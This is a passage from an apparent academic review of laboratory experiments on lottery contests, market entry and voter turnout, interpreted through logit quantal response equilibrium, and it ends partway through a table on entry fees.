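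The separate payment did not change the possible bids or the difference in earnings between any two of them. A logit model in which players care only about expected earnings therefore predicts no effect, but bids fell by a third. Baik and colleagues show that risk aversion can produce this pattern in theory, because a prize gives less added satisfaction to someone who already has a lot of money. But their measure of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict bids, so the evidence for a wealth effect is stronger than the evidence that risk aversion explains it.

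Other experiments show a similar rise and fall. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the 30 experiments in Sheremeta's survey. Their estimates imply that overbidding is greatest when the budget is about 1.4 times the prize, and that each additional player raises the average bid, relative to the Nash bid, by about 20 percentage points. These figures are rough because the experiments differ in many other ways and the analysis gives small and large ones equal weight.

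In most laboratory contests, an average bid above the Nash prediction is weak evidence for the logit rule, because almost any kind of noise would produce it when the budget is as large as the prize. Budgets below twice the Nash bid can separate the explanations, since noise should then lead to underbidding. One of the two experiments in Sheremeta's survey without significant overbidding had such a budget, with a maximum bid of 20 and a Nash bid of 13.5.

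### Four contests with the same Nash bid

Chowdhury and colleagues varied the contest in two ways that leave the Nash bid unchanged. Participants competed in groups of four for a prize of 80 francs, the experiment's currency, and could each bid from 0 to 80. In half of the sessions, a lottery decided who won the whole prize, and in the other half, participants shared the prize in proportion to their bids. The cost of a bid x was either linear (x) or convex (x²/30).

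At the Nash bid, the bid times its marginal cost must equal V(N − 1)/N², which is 15 here. With linear costs, the marginal cost is 1, so the bid is 15. With convex costs, the marginal cost of a bid x is x/15, so x²/15 = 15 and the bid is again 15. Convex costs make low bids cheaper and high bids more expensive. A bid of 15 costs only 7.5, but any bid of 49 or more costs more than the prize is worth.

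Each version had 36 participants, who played 30 rounds, in new groups each round. The averages below cover all the rounds, and the estimates of λ come from the last 15. The measure of fit is 0 if the logit equilibrium does no better than random choice and 1 if it fits perfectly.

| | Nash bid | Average bid | Standard deviation | λ, per dollar | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, linear costs | 15 | 26.2 | 24.1 | 0.267 | 0.46 |
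| Lottery, convex costs | 15 | 29.0 | 18.6 | 0.099 | 0.53 |
| Shared prize, linear costs | 15 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 0.807 | 0.71 |
| Shared prize, convex costs | 15 | 17.7 | 8.6 | 2.488 | 0.96 |

As in Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton's experiment, sharing the prize should make no difference in a logit model with a fixed λ. But the estimates of λ are higher with a shared prize than with a random draw, by a factor of three when costs are linear and 25 when they are convex. Average bids were significantly lower with a shared prize only when costs were convex. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a random draw makes a contest harder to learn, although Chowdhury and colleagues point out that sharing also removes the risk.

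Convex costs brought bids closer to 15 when the prize was shared. In the lottery, they eliminated the largest bids but did not lower the average, because fewer people made very small bids. With linear costs, 8 of the 36 lottery participants effectively stayed out in most of the last 15 rounds by bidding less than 1. With convex costs, most participants bid between 20 and 30.

A plausible explanation is that convex costs made taking part more attractive. With linear costs, a participant's three rivals bid about 79 in total, almost the full value of the prize, so there was little to gain by bidding. With convex costs, fewer rivals bid very aggressively, and a small bid cost almost nothing. A change that does not affect the Nash bid can thus bring in contestants who would otherwise stay out, by changing the cost of small bids and how rivals behave.

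The logit equilibrium can explain why convex costs would encourage small bids, but not why so many participants bid between 20 and 30. Its predicted distribution of bids peaks below 15 under both types of cost. Against three rivals who each bid 29, a bid of 11 earns about 5 francs on average and a bid of 25 loses about 3, so the logit rule always makes the bid of 11 more likely. Fitting the many bids above the peak requires a very low estimate of λ, which flattens the whole distribution and still doesn't produce a cluster between 20 and 30.

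Participants in the convex lottery also lost money, spending an average of 39.4 francs each per round, nearly twice their average winnings of 20. With linear costs, participants spent an average of 26.2 francs. The logit rule implies that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, so the higher cost of high bids should have limited these losses.

A logit equilibrium with one λ for all players also has difficulty explaining who stayed out in the linear lottery. It predicts that equal players are equally likely to bid near zero, so each should do so occasionally. In the experiment, a few participants bid near zero in most rounds. In two of the three sessions, typical bids differed far more between participants than one participant's bids varied between rounds. In the third, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

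Sheremeta's earlier experiments had the same feature. Some participants never made a positive bid, while others bid about 50 of their 60 francs on average. People who bid high in the contest with one prize also tended to bid high in a similar contest with two unequal prizes (rank correlation 0.81). Much of the apparent noise in the combined data therefore comes from some people habitually competing and others habitually staying out.

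## The decision to enter or stay out: noise pulls entry toward one half

A player can stay out of a lottery contest by bidding nothing. In many other contests, joining is a separate decision, as when a firm decides whether to apply for a licence or a politician decides whether to run for office. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, apply quantal response equilibrium to such yes-or-no decisions. With only two options, the predicted participation rate no longer depends on how finely the contest divides the possible bids. Players who choose at random enter half the time, so noise pulls the entry rate towards one half, raising it when fewer than half would enter in Nash equilibrium and lowering it when more than half would.

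### Two crossing lines

Suppose that N equal players decide at the same moment whether to enter, and that each of them enters with probability p. The logit rule for two options makes the odds of entering, p/(1 − p), equal to the exponential of λ times the payoff advantage of entry. Taking logarithms gives Goeree and Holt's equilibrium condition:

(1/λ) · ln(p/(1 − p)) = expected payoff of entering − expected payoff of staying out

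Both payoffs on the right assume that each of the other players enters with probability p.

Goeree and Holt graph the two sides against the entry rate p, with payoffs on the vertical axis. The left side is the payoff advantage that would lead noisy players to enter at rate p. It rises from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1 and crosses zero at one half, because noisy players enter half the time when both choices pay the same. The right side is the actual payoff advantage of entering. In most contests it falls as p rises, because each entrant faces more rivals. It crosses zero at the Nash entry rate, where players are indifferent between entering and staying out.

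The logit equilibrium is where the two lines meet. Raising λ flattens the rising line and moves the equilibrium towards the Nash rate, while lowering λ steepens the line and moves the equilibrium towards one half.

### Why entry lies between the Nash rate and one half

Goeree and Holt's Proposition 2 covers games in which entry becomes less attractive as others enter more often. In these games, the quantal response entry rate lies between the Nash rate and one half.

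1. At the Nash rate, the falling line is at zero. The rising line is below zero, because it reaches zero only at one half.
2. At an entry rate of one half, the rising line is at zero. The falling line is now below zero, because it reached zero at the Nash rate and has kept falling.
3. The rising line therefore starts below the falling line and ends above it, so the two must meet somewhere in between. They can't meet twice, because one always rises and the other always falls.

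The same argument in reverse shows that noise lowers entry when the Nash rate is above one half. If the Nash rate is one half, noise does not change the entry rate. If staying out is always better, the Nash rate is zero, and some noisy players still enter, but fewer than half.

The proof works for any noise with the same distribution for both options, not only logit noise. It needs only a rising curve that crosses zero at one half, and all such noise produces one.

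The pull toward one half depends on entry becoming less attractive as more people enter. Suppose instead that it becomes more attractive, as when people decide whether to join a protest, and that its advantage over staying out is p − 0.3, where p is the entry rate. There are three Nash equilibria, with entry rates of 0, 0.3 and 1. At λ = 10, the only logit equilibrium has an entry rate above 99%. A little noise makes some people join, which gives the rest a reason to join too, and entry rises well past one half.

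### A three-person congestion game

In a simple game with falling returns, three people decide whether to use a facility with room for two. An entrant earns 1, or nothing if all three enter. A player who stays out receives a fixed outside option. If each player enters with probability p, both of an entrant's rivals enter with probability p², so entering is worth 1 − p² on average.

With an outside option of 0.91, players are indifferent when p² = 0.09, so the Nash entry rate p is 0.30. With an outside option of 0.36, they are indifferent when p² = 0.64, so the rate is 0.80. Noise raises the first rate and lowers the second, moving both toward one half.

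| λ | Entry rate, outside option 0.91 | Entry rate, outside option 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Infinity (Nash equilibrium) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

At λ = 10, the expected number of entrants rises from 0.9 to about 1.1 in the first case and falls from 2.4 to about 2.2 in the second.

Noise can lower or raise the players' average payoff. When the outside option is 0.91, noise increases entry, and the extra crowding lowers the average payoff from 0.91 to 0.89. When the outside option is 0.36, some players stay out by mistake, which leaves more room for the others and raises the average payoff from 0.36 to 0.43. In Nash equilibrium, competition for places reduces the expected payoff from entering to the value of the outside option, so a mistake that reduces entry benefits everyone else.

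The proposition also makes the model easy to refute. With an outside option of 0.91, the entry rate must be between 0.30, the Nash rate, and 0.50, whatever the value of λ. The model could not explain an observed rate of 0.20 or 0.60 if there were enough data to rule out chance.

This test assumes that all three players enter at the same rate. The congestion game also has Nash equilibria in which two particular players always enter and the third always stays out, for an overall entry rate of two thirds. Players who meet repeatedly might settle into such roles. Experimenters can make this less likely by forming new groups each round and giving players no way to tell each other apart.

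### Market-entry experiments

Goeree and Holt use the proposition to explain why some market-entry experiments find too much entry and others too little.

In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) had groups of 20 people decide whether to enter a market whose capacity changed from round to round. Staying out paid 1. Entering paid 1 plus twice the difference between the capacity and the number of entrants, so each additional entrant reduced every other entrant's payoff by 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the entry rate is (capacity − 1)/19, or 11% for a capacity of 3 and 84% for a capacity of 17. The number of entrants followed capacity closely, but it was above the equilibrium level when capacity was low and below it when capacity was high. Neither a general taste for competing nor a general fear of losing would explain both deviations,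 because each would shift entry in the same direction at every capacity.

The steep fall in returns helps explain why entry stayed so close to capacity: a small excess of entrants lowers the return to entry so much that even noisy players respond. At λ = 1, the logit entry rate for a capacity of 3 is 15%, compared with the Nash rate of 11%. If each additional entrant reduced the others' returns by only 0.2, the Nash rate would be the same but the logit rate would be 31%.

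Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of 12 to 16 people decide whether to compete. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In the baseline version, the computer ranked the entrants at random. Entrants as a group break even when there are five more of them than the capacity, which in most of the games means that over half the group enters. Fewer people than that entered in the baseline, as the pull towards one half implies. (More entered when rank depended on skill, which Camerer and Lovallo attribute to overconfidence.)

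Fischbacher and Thöni (2001), in *Inefficient Excess Entry in an Experimental Winner-Take-All Market*, studied a game closer to a lottery contest, in which one randomly chosen entrant won a prize. Too many people entered, and the excess was larger in larger groups. A numerical example shows how noise can produce both results. Suppose that the prize is 100 and staying out pays 25. If each of N people enters with probability p, an entrant can expect to win

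100 · (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (N·p)

| Potential entrants | Nash: entry rate | Nash: expected entrants | Logit, λ = 0.1: entry rate | Logit, λ = 0.1: expected entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 4.0 | 58% | 3.5 |
| 12 | 33% | 4.0 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 24 | 16% | 3.9 | 27% | 6.6 |

In Nash equilibrium about four players enter whatever the size of the group, because with four entrants the chance of winning is worth about as much as staying out. The equilibrium entry rate therefore falls as the group grows, and the further it falls below one half, the more noise can raise it. With 24 potential entrants, those who enter earn about 15 on average, when they could have had 25 by staying out. With only six, the equilibrium rate is about two thirds, so noise lowers it and too few enter.

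Experiments on candidate entry show similar errors. In *Candidate Entry and Political Polarization*, Großer and Palfrey (2018) observed too little entry where theory predicts high rates and too much where it predicts low ones, and they note that logit equilibrium implies this pattern. In *Citizen Candidates in a Lab*, Elbittar, Gomberg and Trujano-Ochoa (2021) varied the cost of running and the candidates' political positions. Entry changed as the theory predicts, but many people ran from disadvantaged positions. As with overbidding in lottery contests, almost any kind of noise would produce the pattern in these entry experiments, so it is only weak support for the logit rule.

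### Voting as a contest between groups

An election is a contest in which each side's bid is the number of supporters who turn out. Voting takes time and effort, which voters don't get back if their side loses. One vote rarely decides the result, so turning out raises the side's chance of winning only slightly, as a small bid does in a lottery contest.

Schram and Sonnemans (1996), in *Voter Turnout as a Participation Game*, compared two kinds of election with 12, 14 or 28 voters, in which everyone had the same known cost of voting. Turnout fell from around 50% to around 20% in winner-take-all elections, and from around 30% to around 20% in elections with proportional representation, where each side's payoff depended on its share of the votes.

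Goeree and Holt show that a logit equilibrium can reproduce this pattern if λ rises as people gain experience. At low values of λ, turnout is higher in the winner-take-all election. As λ rises, turnout falls under both rules and the difference shrinks. These games have several Nash equilibria, though, including some with high turnout under the winner-take-all rule. Goeree and Holt use the symmetric equilibrium with low turnout for comparison. Turnout in the early rounds may partly reflect people trying to work out which equilibrium the others expected.

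In *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) avoided this difficulty by giving each voter a private cost of voting, so that every election had a single Nash equilibrium. Electorates had 3, 9, 27 or 51 members, divided into a minority and a majority party. The majority had one more member than the minority in "toss-up" elections and twice as many members in "landslide" elections. Members of the winning party received 105 points and members of the losing party 5, while a tie gave everyone 55. The cost of voting was the loss of a bonus for abstaining, which the computer drew at random between 0 and 55 points for each voter. The instructions didn't mention voting or elections.

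A vote changes the result only if it breaks a tie or creates one, and either change is worth 50 points to the voter. If π is the probability that a vote does either, voting is worth 50π on average. In Nash equilibrium, members of each party vote when their own cost is below the party's cut-off, which equals 50π. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 55, so the party's turnout is its cut-off divided by 55.

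In the form of the logit rule that Levine and Palfrey estimated, a voter with cost c votes with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(c/100 − π/2)))

Dividing the cost by 100 expresses it as a fraction of the gain from winning, so λ here is measured per 100 points. The chance of being decisive, π, depends on everyone else's turnout, which is also noisy.

Levine and Palfrey estimated λ at 7 using all their data. The next table compares turnout in the Nash equilibrium and in the logit equilibrium at λ = 7 with actual turnout in 1,500 of the elections. The actual turnout figures come from *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery* (Merlo and Palfrey, 2013), which did not analyse the three-voter elections, so the table omits them.

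| Minority and majority members | Minority: Nash | Minority: logit | Minority: observed | Majority: Nash | Majority: logit | Majority: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 42% | 44% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 47% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| 9 and 18 | 27% | 30% | 38% | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| 13 and 14 | 30% | 35% | 39% | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 21% | 24% | 33% | 17% | 23% | 27% |
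| 25 and 26 | 24% | 30% | 39% | 24% | 30% | 36% |

As Nash equilibrium predicts, turnout was generally lower in larger electorates, higher in closer elections, and higher in the minority party than in the majority, whose members are more tempted to leave the voting to others. But turnout fell much less with the size of the electorate than predicted. In the closest elections, predicted turnout halves as the electorate grows from 9 voters to 51, while observed turnout fell by only about a fifth.

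With nine voters, Nash turnout is already fairly close to one half, so noise has little effect. In larger electorates a vote is less likely to be decisive, so Nash turnout falls further below one half and noise raises it more. At λ = 7, the logit equilibrium accounts for most of the turnout above the Nash level among majorities in electorates of 27. It accounts for less than half of that additional turnout among minorities in landslide elections of the same size, and for only about a quarter when the minority has 17 members.

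When the two sides differ, noise does not always pull turnout towards one half, as the three-voter elections with a minority of one show. In Nash equilibrium, the lone voter turns out 54% of the time and each member of the majority 64%. At λ = 7, majority turnout falls towards one half, to about 61%, but the lone voter's turnout rises slightly, to 55%, because the majority's lower turnout makes the lone voter's vote more likely to matter. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, note that Levine and Palfrey's participants departed from the Nash prediction in the same directions, with the minority voting slightly more than predicted and the majority much less.

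### Turnout in large elections

In a national election, one vote has almost no chance of deciding the result, so in a standard model hardly anyone with a positive cost of voting votes. Levine and Palfrey used their estimate of λ to calculate turnout in a logit equilibrium, assuming that costs are spread evenly from zero upwards and that deciding the election is worth 100 times the average cost of voting. The predicted turnout is about 48%, close to the 49–55% of the voting-age population who voted in US presidential elections from 1970 until the early 2010s.

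Because π is effectively zero, a voter with the average cost loses 0.01 by voting, as a fraction of the value of deciding the election, and so votes with probability 1/(1 + exp(7 × 0.01)), or 48%. This is close to one half because the cost is small compared with the noise.

The close match with actual turnout is therefore weak evidence for the model. It depends on assuming that a λ estimated from small sums in a laboratory also applies to national elections, and on the assumed ratio of benefits to costs. If deciding the election were worth only 10 times the average cost, the predicted turnout would be 34%. The calculation does show that turnout can be substantial when people respond to costs and benefits, provided they respond imprecisely.

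### Can turnout data identify the motive?

Merlo and Palfrey used the experiment to test four accounts of why people vote. In the first, voters care only about their own earnings. The other three add concern for fellow party members, enjoyment of voting, or a sense of duty to follow the rule that would be best for the party if all its members followed it. Every account included logit noise, so the comparison tested the voters' motives and not the noise itself.

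They treated the highest possible cost of voting as unknown, estimated it under each model, and compared the estimates with the true value, 0.55 of the gain from winning. The model with self-interested voters gave an estimate of 0.57 and a λ of about 4. It predicted turnout of 44%, 35% and 32% for electorates of 9, 27 and 51, almost the same as the observed 44%, 34% and 33%.

The other three models fitted average turnout about equally well, so turnout alone could not separate the motives. The hidden cost ruled out only the duty model, which estimated the highest cost at 5.9, more than ten times the true value. Concern for the party and enjoyment of voting remained possible motives, but adding either to self-interest did not significantly improve the fit.

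The two estimates of λ point to a difficulty for the logit rule. Levine and Palfrey's estimate of 7 uses each voter's actual cost, whereas Merlo and Palfrey's estimate of about 4 ignores it. Plausibly, people responded to their own costs more consistently than the lower λ predicts, while average turnout in the larger elections was above what the higher λ predicts. If so, no single λ can fully fit both patterns.

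### When more than half turn out

Kuo and Wang repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan and found turnout that noise can't explain. They kept Levine and Palfrey's payoffs and costs but had participants name a cut-off before seeing their cost, rather than choose whether to vote after seeing it. The computer then voted for anyone whose cost was no higher than their cut-off. Each group of nine played 50 toss-up elections and 50 landslides.

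| | Nash | Logit, λ = 5.98 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide, minority | 41% | 42% | 52% |
| Landslide, majority | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Toss-up, minority | 46% | 47% | 59% |
| Toss-up, majority | 45% | 47% | 52% |

Nash turnout is below one half in all four rows, but observed turnout is above one half in three of them. No value of λ produces this result. Average turnout in a logit equilibrium exceeds one half only if a voter with the average cost of 27.5 points gains by voting, which requires more than a 55% chance of being decisive. In these elections, the chance stays below that at every λ.

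The participants responded to their incentives. They raised their cut-offs by about 3.5 points after an election in which their vote could have been decisive, and set higher cut-offs in close elections. But their cut-offs drifted slightly upwards over the 50 rounds, away from the Nash prediction, when learning should have brought them closer to it.

Minority members, but not majority members, also raised their cut-offs after winning or tying. Kuo and Wang conclude that people get additional satisfaction from an upset. Adding a 16.7-point bonus for this to the logit model raises predicted minority turnout to 52% in landslides and 56% in toss-ups. Predicted majority turnout also rises, to 42% and 48%, because higher minority turnout makes the majority's votes more likely to affect the outcome. The bonus significantly improves the fit, although observed majority turnout in toss-ups is still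 above the prediction.

The difference from Levine and Palfrey's results might come from the participants or from how they made their decisions. Naming a cut-off in advance is less familiar than deciding whether to vote at a known cost. Kuo and Wang also ran four training sessions in which people saw their cost before choosing, and turnout was again above the Nash prediction in all four roles. That makes the cut-off method a less likely cause, but four sessions are too few to rule it out.

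## Experiments in which contestants first enter and then bid

In a market-entry game, the experimenter sets what each entrant earns for a given number of entrants, but in a contest with an entry stage, those earnings also depend on how hard the entrants compete. Each of n players first chooses either an outside option that pays F for certain or a place in a lottery contest for a prize worth V. The entrants then bid. A player who expects reckless bidding has a reason to stay out, so expected mistakes in bidding affect entry.

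### The Nash entry rate

With k rivals, an entrant's Nash bid is kV/(k + 1)², which leaves an average payoff of V/(k + 1)². Let q be the probability that each of the other players enters, and P(k) the resulting probability of meeting exactly k rivals. The value of entering is then

P(0)·V + P(1)·V/4 + P(2)·V/9 + … + P(n − 1)·V/n²

At the Nash entry rate q, players are indifferent between entering and staying out, so this sum equals F. The sum falls steadily from V to V/n² as q rises from 0 to 1. *Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2022) proves that exactly one q solves the equation if F lies between those two values.

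With six players and a prize of 120, an entrant earns 120 if alone, 30 against one rival, 13.3 against two, 7.5 against three, 4.8 against four and 3.3 against five. An outside option of 6 gives an entry rate of 0.771, or 4.6 entrants on average. Raising the outside option to 48 lowers the entry rate to 0.232, or 1.4 entrants. An entrant then earns more than the outside option only if no one else enters, which happens 27% of the time.

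### Solving the game backwards with noise

A two-stage logit equilibrium applies the logit rule to both the decision to enter and the choice of bid. If entrants learn how many rivals they have before they bid, the calculation starts with the bidding stage and then moves back to entry.

1. For each possible number of entrants m, find the logit equilibrium of the bidding contest.
2. Work out what an entrant earns in it. Equal entrants each win 1/m of the time, so they earn V/m minus the average bid.
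3. Average these earnings over the number of rivals, given an entry rate q. Call the result U(q).
4. Find the entry rate that solves q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(U(q) − F))).

If entrants don't learn the number of rivals, their bids depend on q, and the two stages have to be solved together.

Overbidding matters for entry because every extra point on the average bid takes a point off an entrant's average earnings (step 2). Suppose there are two potential entrants and a prize of 100, which a lone entrant gets without bidding. In Nash equilibrium, two entrants bid 25 each and earn 25 each on average. At the precision that Lim, Matros and Turocy estimated for pairs (λ = 0.064 for a prize of 100), they bid 34.5 on average and earn only 15.5. The table separates the effects of noise in the entry and bidding stages.

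| Outside option | Nash entry rate | Noise in entry only | Noise in entry and bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 66% | 62% |
| 65 | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| 80 | 27% | 37% | 35% |

The earlier proof that noise pulls entry towards one half takes the payoffs from entering as given, but here noisy bidding also lowers those payoffs. Both effects reduce entry when the Nash rate is above one half. When it is below one half, the pull towards one half raises entry while the lower payoffs reduce it. In the middle row, the lower payoffs have the larger effect, so noise moves entry slightly away from one half.

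### Six potential entrants and two outside options

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, ran the six-player game above with 216 students. Each group of six stayed together for 41 rounds. Everyone started each round with 120 points, and those who entered could bid any whole number of these points for the prize of 120. The outside option was 6 points in half of the sessions and 48 in the other half. Within each half, entrants in some sessions learned how many others had entered before they bid, and in the other sessions they never found out. Each of the four versions had nine groups.

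In Nash equilibrium, disclosing the number of entrants changes neither the entry rate nor the average bid. An entrant who doesn't know the number of rivals bids the average of what they would bid against each possible number, weighted by its probability.

The next table compares behaviour in rounds 26–40, after entry had stopped declining, with the Nash prediction and the logit equilibrium that Boosey and colleagues fitted. Bids are averages among entrants.

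| | Entry: Nash | Entry: logit | Entry: observed | Bid: Nash | Bid: logit | Bid: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 6, number disclosed | 77% | 53% | 57% | 19.9 | 29.6 | 35.4 |
| Option 6, not disclosed | 77% | 54% | 48% | 19.9 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
| Option 48, number disclosed | 23% | 36% | 37% | 20.5 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| Option 48, not disclosed | 23% | 36% | 36% | 20.5 | 51.5 | 28.9 |

Fewer people entered than the Nash equilibrium predicts when the outside option was low, and more entered when it was high. The logit equilibrium's predictions are within about six percentage points of all four observed entry rates, while the Nash predictions are off by 13 to 29 points.

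Groups bid more in total than predicted, even though fewer people entered. With the low option, about three people per group entered instead of the predicted 4.6, but a group's bids totalled between 120 and 130 points, compared with a prediction of 92.

With the high option, entrants earned significantly less than the 48 points they had given up. The average entry rates and bids imply that they earned about 5 points when they knew the number of entrants and about 23 when they didn't. A dollar was worth 60 points and only five rounds counted for pay, so the expected loss from a 43-point mistake was only about nine cents.

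With the low option, entrants earned slightly less than those who stayed out, although the difference was significant only without disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with the logit explanation of the 57% entry rate in the first row, because a logit rule predicts entry above one half only if entering earns more than staying out. In the fitted equilibrium, entering earns about 1.4 points more, but only because the model predicts lower bids than people made. The model therefore fits that entry rate partly because it underestimates bids.

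Another problem is that quantal response equilibrium requires beliefs to be correct. Before the last round, Boosey and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others would enter. With the high option, the average guess was 3.2 with disclosure and 2.9 without, while the usual numbers were 1.9 and 1.8. People who expected so many rivals had even less reason to enter than the model assumes.

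Disclosure also raised entry from 48% to 57% when the option was low, which neither equilibrium predicts. *Entry in contests with incomplete information* (2019) reports a separate experiment that also found more entry when contestants learned the number of entrants, although there was too much entry in both cases.

### Why one noise parameter needed rescaling

Boosey and colleagues looked for the single noise parameter that came closest to all eight averages, four entry rates and four bids. An ordinary λ, measured per point, did not work. At λ = 0.1, the model matches the entry rates of 53% and 54% for the low option, but it predicts that only about 26% enter when the option is 48, because people in the model then rarely make mistakes that lose them tens of points. At λ = 0.0125, the model matches entry with the high option, but with the low option it predicts average bids of about 50 and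 an entry rate of about 46%.

They address this by dividing every payoff by the outside option before applying the logit rule. The best-fitting parameter on this scale is 0.6, which is equivalent to λ = 0.1 per point when the option is 6 and 0.0125 when it is 48. They justify this with evidence that people judge differences in prices and costs in proportion to a reference amount, which here is the payment for staying out.

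Rescaling is a substantial extra assumption. Under the ordinary logit rule, the noise doesn't grow with the stakes, but rescaling makes it eight times larger when the option is eight times larger. That may be plausible for the entry decision, where people compare the contest with the option. It is harder to defend for the bidding stage, because the entrants have already given up the option and are competing for the same 120 points in every version.

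The rescaled model predicts average bids of about 30 with the low option and 51 with the high one. With disclosure, bids rose from 35 to 46, though not significantly. Without disclosure, they fell from 45 to 29, where the model predicts 51. An unscaled λ of 0.1 would have predicted about 27 for this last group, close to what they bid, but would have fit the entry rate less well. In this version, the entry decisions look much noisier than the bids.

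Boosey and colleagues attribute the restrained bidding to the chance that an entrant is alone in the contest, which would make any positive bid a waste. High-option entrants had a real chance of being alone, whereas low-option entrants had hardly any.

### Bidding after the number of rivals is known

Once entrants know how many rivals they have, the outside option no longer affects what any bid will earn. A contest between two entrants who gave up 6 points is therefore the same game as one between two who gave up 48, but people played the two differently.

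| Number of entrants | Nash bid | Overbidding, option 6 | Overbidding, option 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 54% | 125% |
| 3 | 26.7 | 46% | 75% |
| 5 | 19.2 | 51% | about 50% |

Two entrants who had given up 48 points bid an average of almost 70 each for a prize that each won half the time, so they lost money even before counting the option. A logit model with the same λ in both versions predicts no difference at all. The rescaled model predicts higher bids with the high option, but not that the difference should vanish once there are five entrants. (Boosey and colleagues explain the pattern with a combination of joy of winning and regret about having entered.)

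Lone entrants give the clearest evidence about noise. They won whatever they bid, so their best bid was zero, as stated in the instructions. In the high-option version, they bid zero in 34 of 35 cases. A logit rule at λ = 0.0125 would produce a zero only about 9% of the time, given the 21 possible bids in Boosey and colleagues' calculations. People who bid erratically against rivals made almost no mistakes when the best choice was obvious, so the amount of noise seems to depend on how hard the problem is as well as on how much a mistake reduces earnings.

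### When players can watch others enter

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, also used groups of six, but let participants see, while deciding, how many of their group had already entered or stayed out. In each of 50 rounds, the 102 participants had 15 seconds to choose between a sure 10 points and a lottery contest. The prize was 50 points in some sessions and 200 in others. Entrants could bid up to 100 points, and a lone entrant received the prize without bidding.

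Because players can see how many others have entered, the Nash equilibrium predicts a specific number of entrants instead of a probability of entry. People should enter as long as they would earn more than 10 from the contest after joining. With a prize of 50, two entrants earn 12.5 each and three would earn 5.6, so two should enter. With a prize of 200, four entrants earn 12.5 each and five would earn 8, so four should enter.

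| | Prize 50 | Prize 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash number of entrants | 2 | 4 |
| Average number, rounds 1–25 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number, rounds 26–50 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| **Entrants' earnings compared with the outside option, rounds 26–50** | | |
| Two entrants | −2.7 | +16.8 |
| Three entrants | −7.1 | +12.2 |
| Four entrants | −9.4 | +6.1 |
| Five entrants | −16.0 | +6.6 |

More people entered than predicted when the prize was small, and fewer when it was large, although the evidence for the shortfall is weaker (p = 0.125 in the second half). As a result, earnings did not even out between the contest and the outside option. Entrants kept losing by competing for the small prize, and people who stayed out of the contest for the large prize kept passing up a profit.

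The bids help explain the earnings. In the last ten rounds, pairs competing for the small prize still bid 41% more than the Nash amount. Groups of three and four competing for the large prize bid almost exactly the Nash amount, and groups of five bid 29% less. Bids were limited to 100 points, which was twice the small prize but half the large one, so noise could raise bids much more in the small contest. Overbidding in the small contest should have discouraged people from entering it, but too many still did.

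Morgan and colleagues fitted a logit model to the entry decisions alone. They used entrants' actual earnings as the value of entering, assumed that players decide one after another in random order, and solved the model backward from the last player. The estimates of λ were 0.063 per point for the small prize and 0.064 for the large one, and the model fitted the distribution of the number of entrants well. Getting nearly the same λ from prizes of such different size supports the model, but it doesn't test Boosey and colleagues' rescaling because the outside option was 10 in both versions.

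At this λ, someone offered a choice between 100 and 110 points would take the larger sum only about 65% of the time. The article's figure is no more than one third, but its formula gives 65%. Morgan and colleagues doubt that people would choose so badly if they faced the two sums directly. As with the lone entrants, the estimate may reflect how hard it is to work out what a contest is worth, rather than a general carelessness about money.

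Some of the excess entry may also come from timing. In small-prize contests that ended with two entrants, the second usually waited until the last moment to enter. If two people do this at once, neither can react to the other, and the contest accidentally ends up with three entrants.

Free entry only partly corrected overbidding in Morgan and colleagues' experiment, though they had thought it might do so by driving out those who bid too much. On a scale from 0, where everyone enters equally often, to 1, where the same people always enter, their groups averaged 0.63 with the small prize and 0.72 with the large one. But among the people who entered the small contest most often, 85% earned less than they would have by staying out. A symmetric logit model misses these lasting differences between people, even if it correctly predicts the average number of entrants.

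### Entry fees

An entry fee has the same effect on incentives as an outside option, since a player who enters gives up the same amount either way. Anderson and Stafford's participants first decided whether to pay a fee and enter, then learned who had entered, and then bid. The fee and unequal costs both reduced entry, and far fewer people took part than theory predicts. Total spending rose with the number of competitors and fell with an entry fee. Unequal costs did not generally reduce spending, although theory predicts that they should.

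High bids are one possible explanation for the low participation. Morgan and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments includes Anderson and Stafford's contests with equal costs, in which 31 people competed for a prize of 20 and 47 for a prize of 40, in groups of two to ten. Each contest was played only once, so nobody could learn from repeating it. Total bids were between 1.8 and 3.6 times the Nash prediction. With four players and a prize of 20, the average bid was about 9, so each player won 5 on average and made a net loss of about 4. If people expected similar bidding in the contests with a fee, many had good reason to stay out. In the two-stage logit equilibrium, this second-stage effect can push participation well below a prediction that assumes Nash bids.

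Duffy and colleagues found a pattern that noise explains less well. Their 120 participants, in groups of two or three, faced six entry fees for a contest with a prize of 100. Each participant chose whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing the others' choices.

| Fee | Groups of two: Nash entry | Groups of two: observed | Groups of three: Nash entry | Groups of three: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
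| 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 11 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 81% |
| 25 | 100% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
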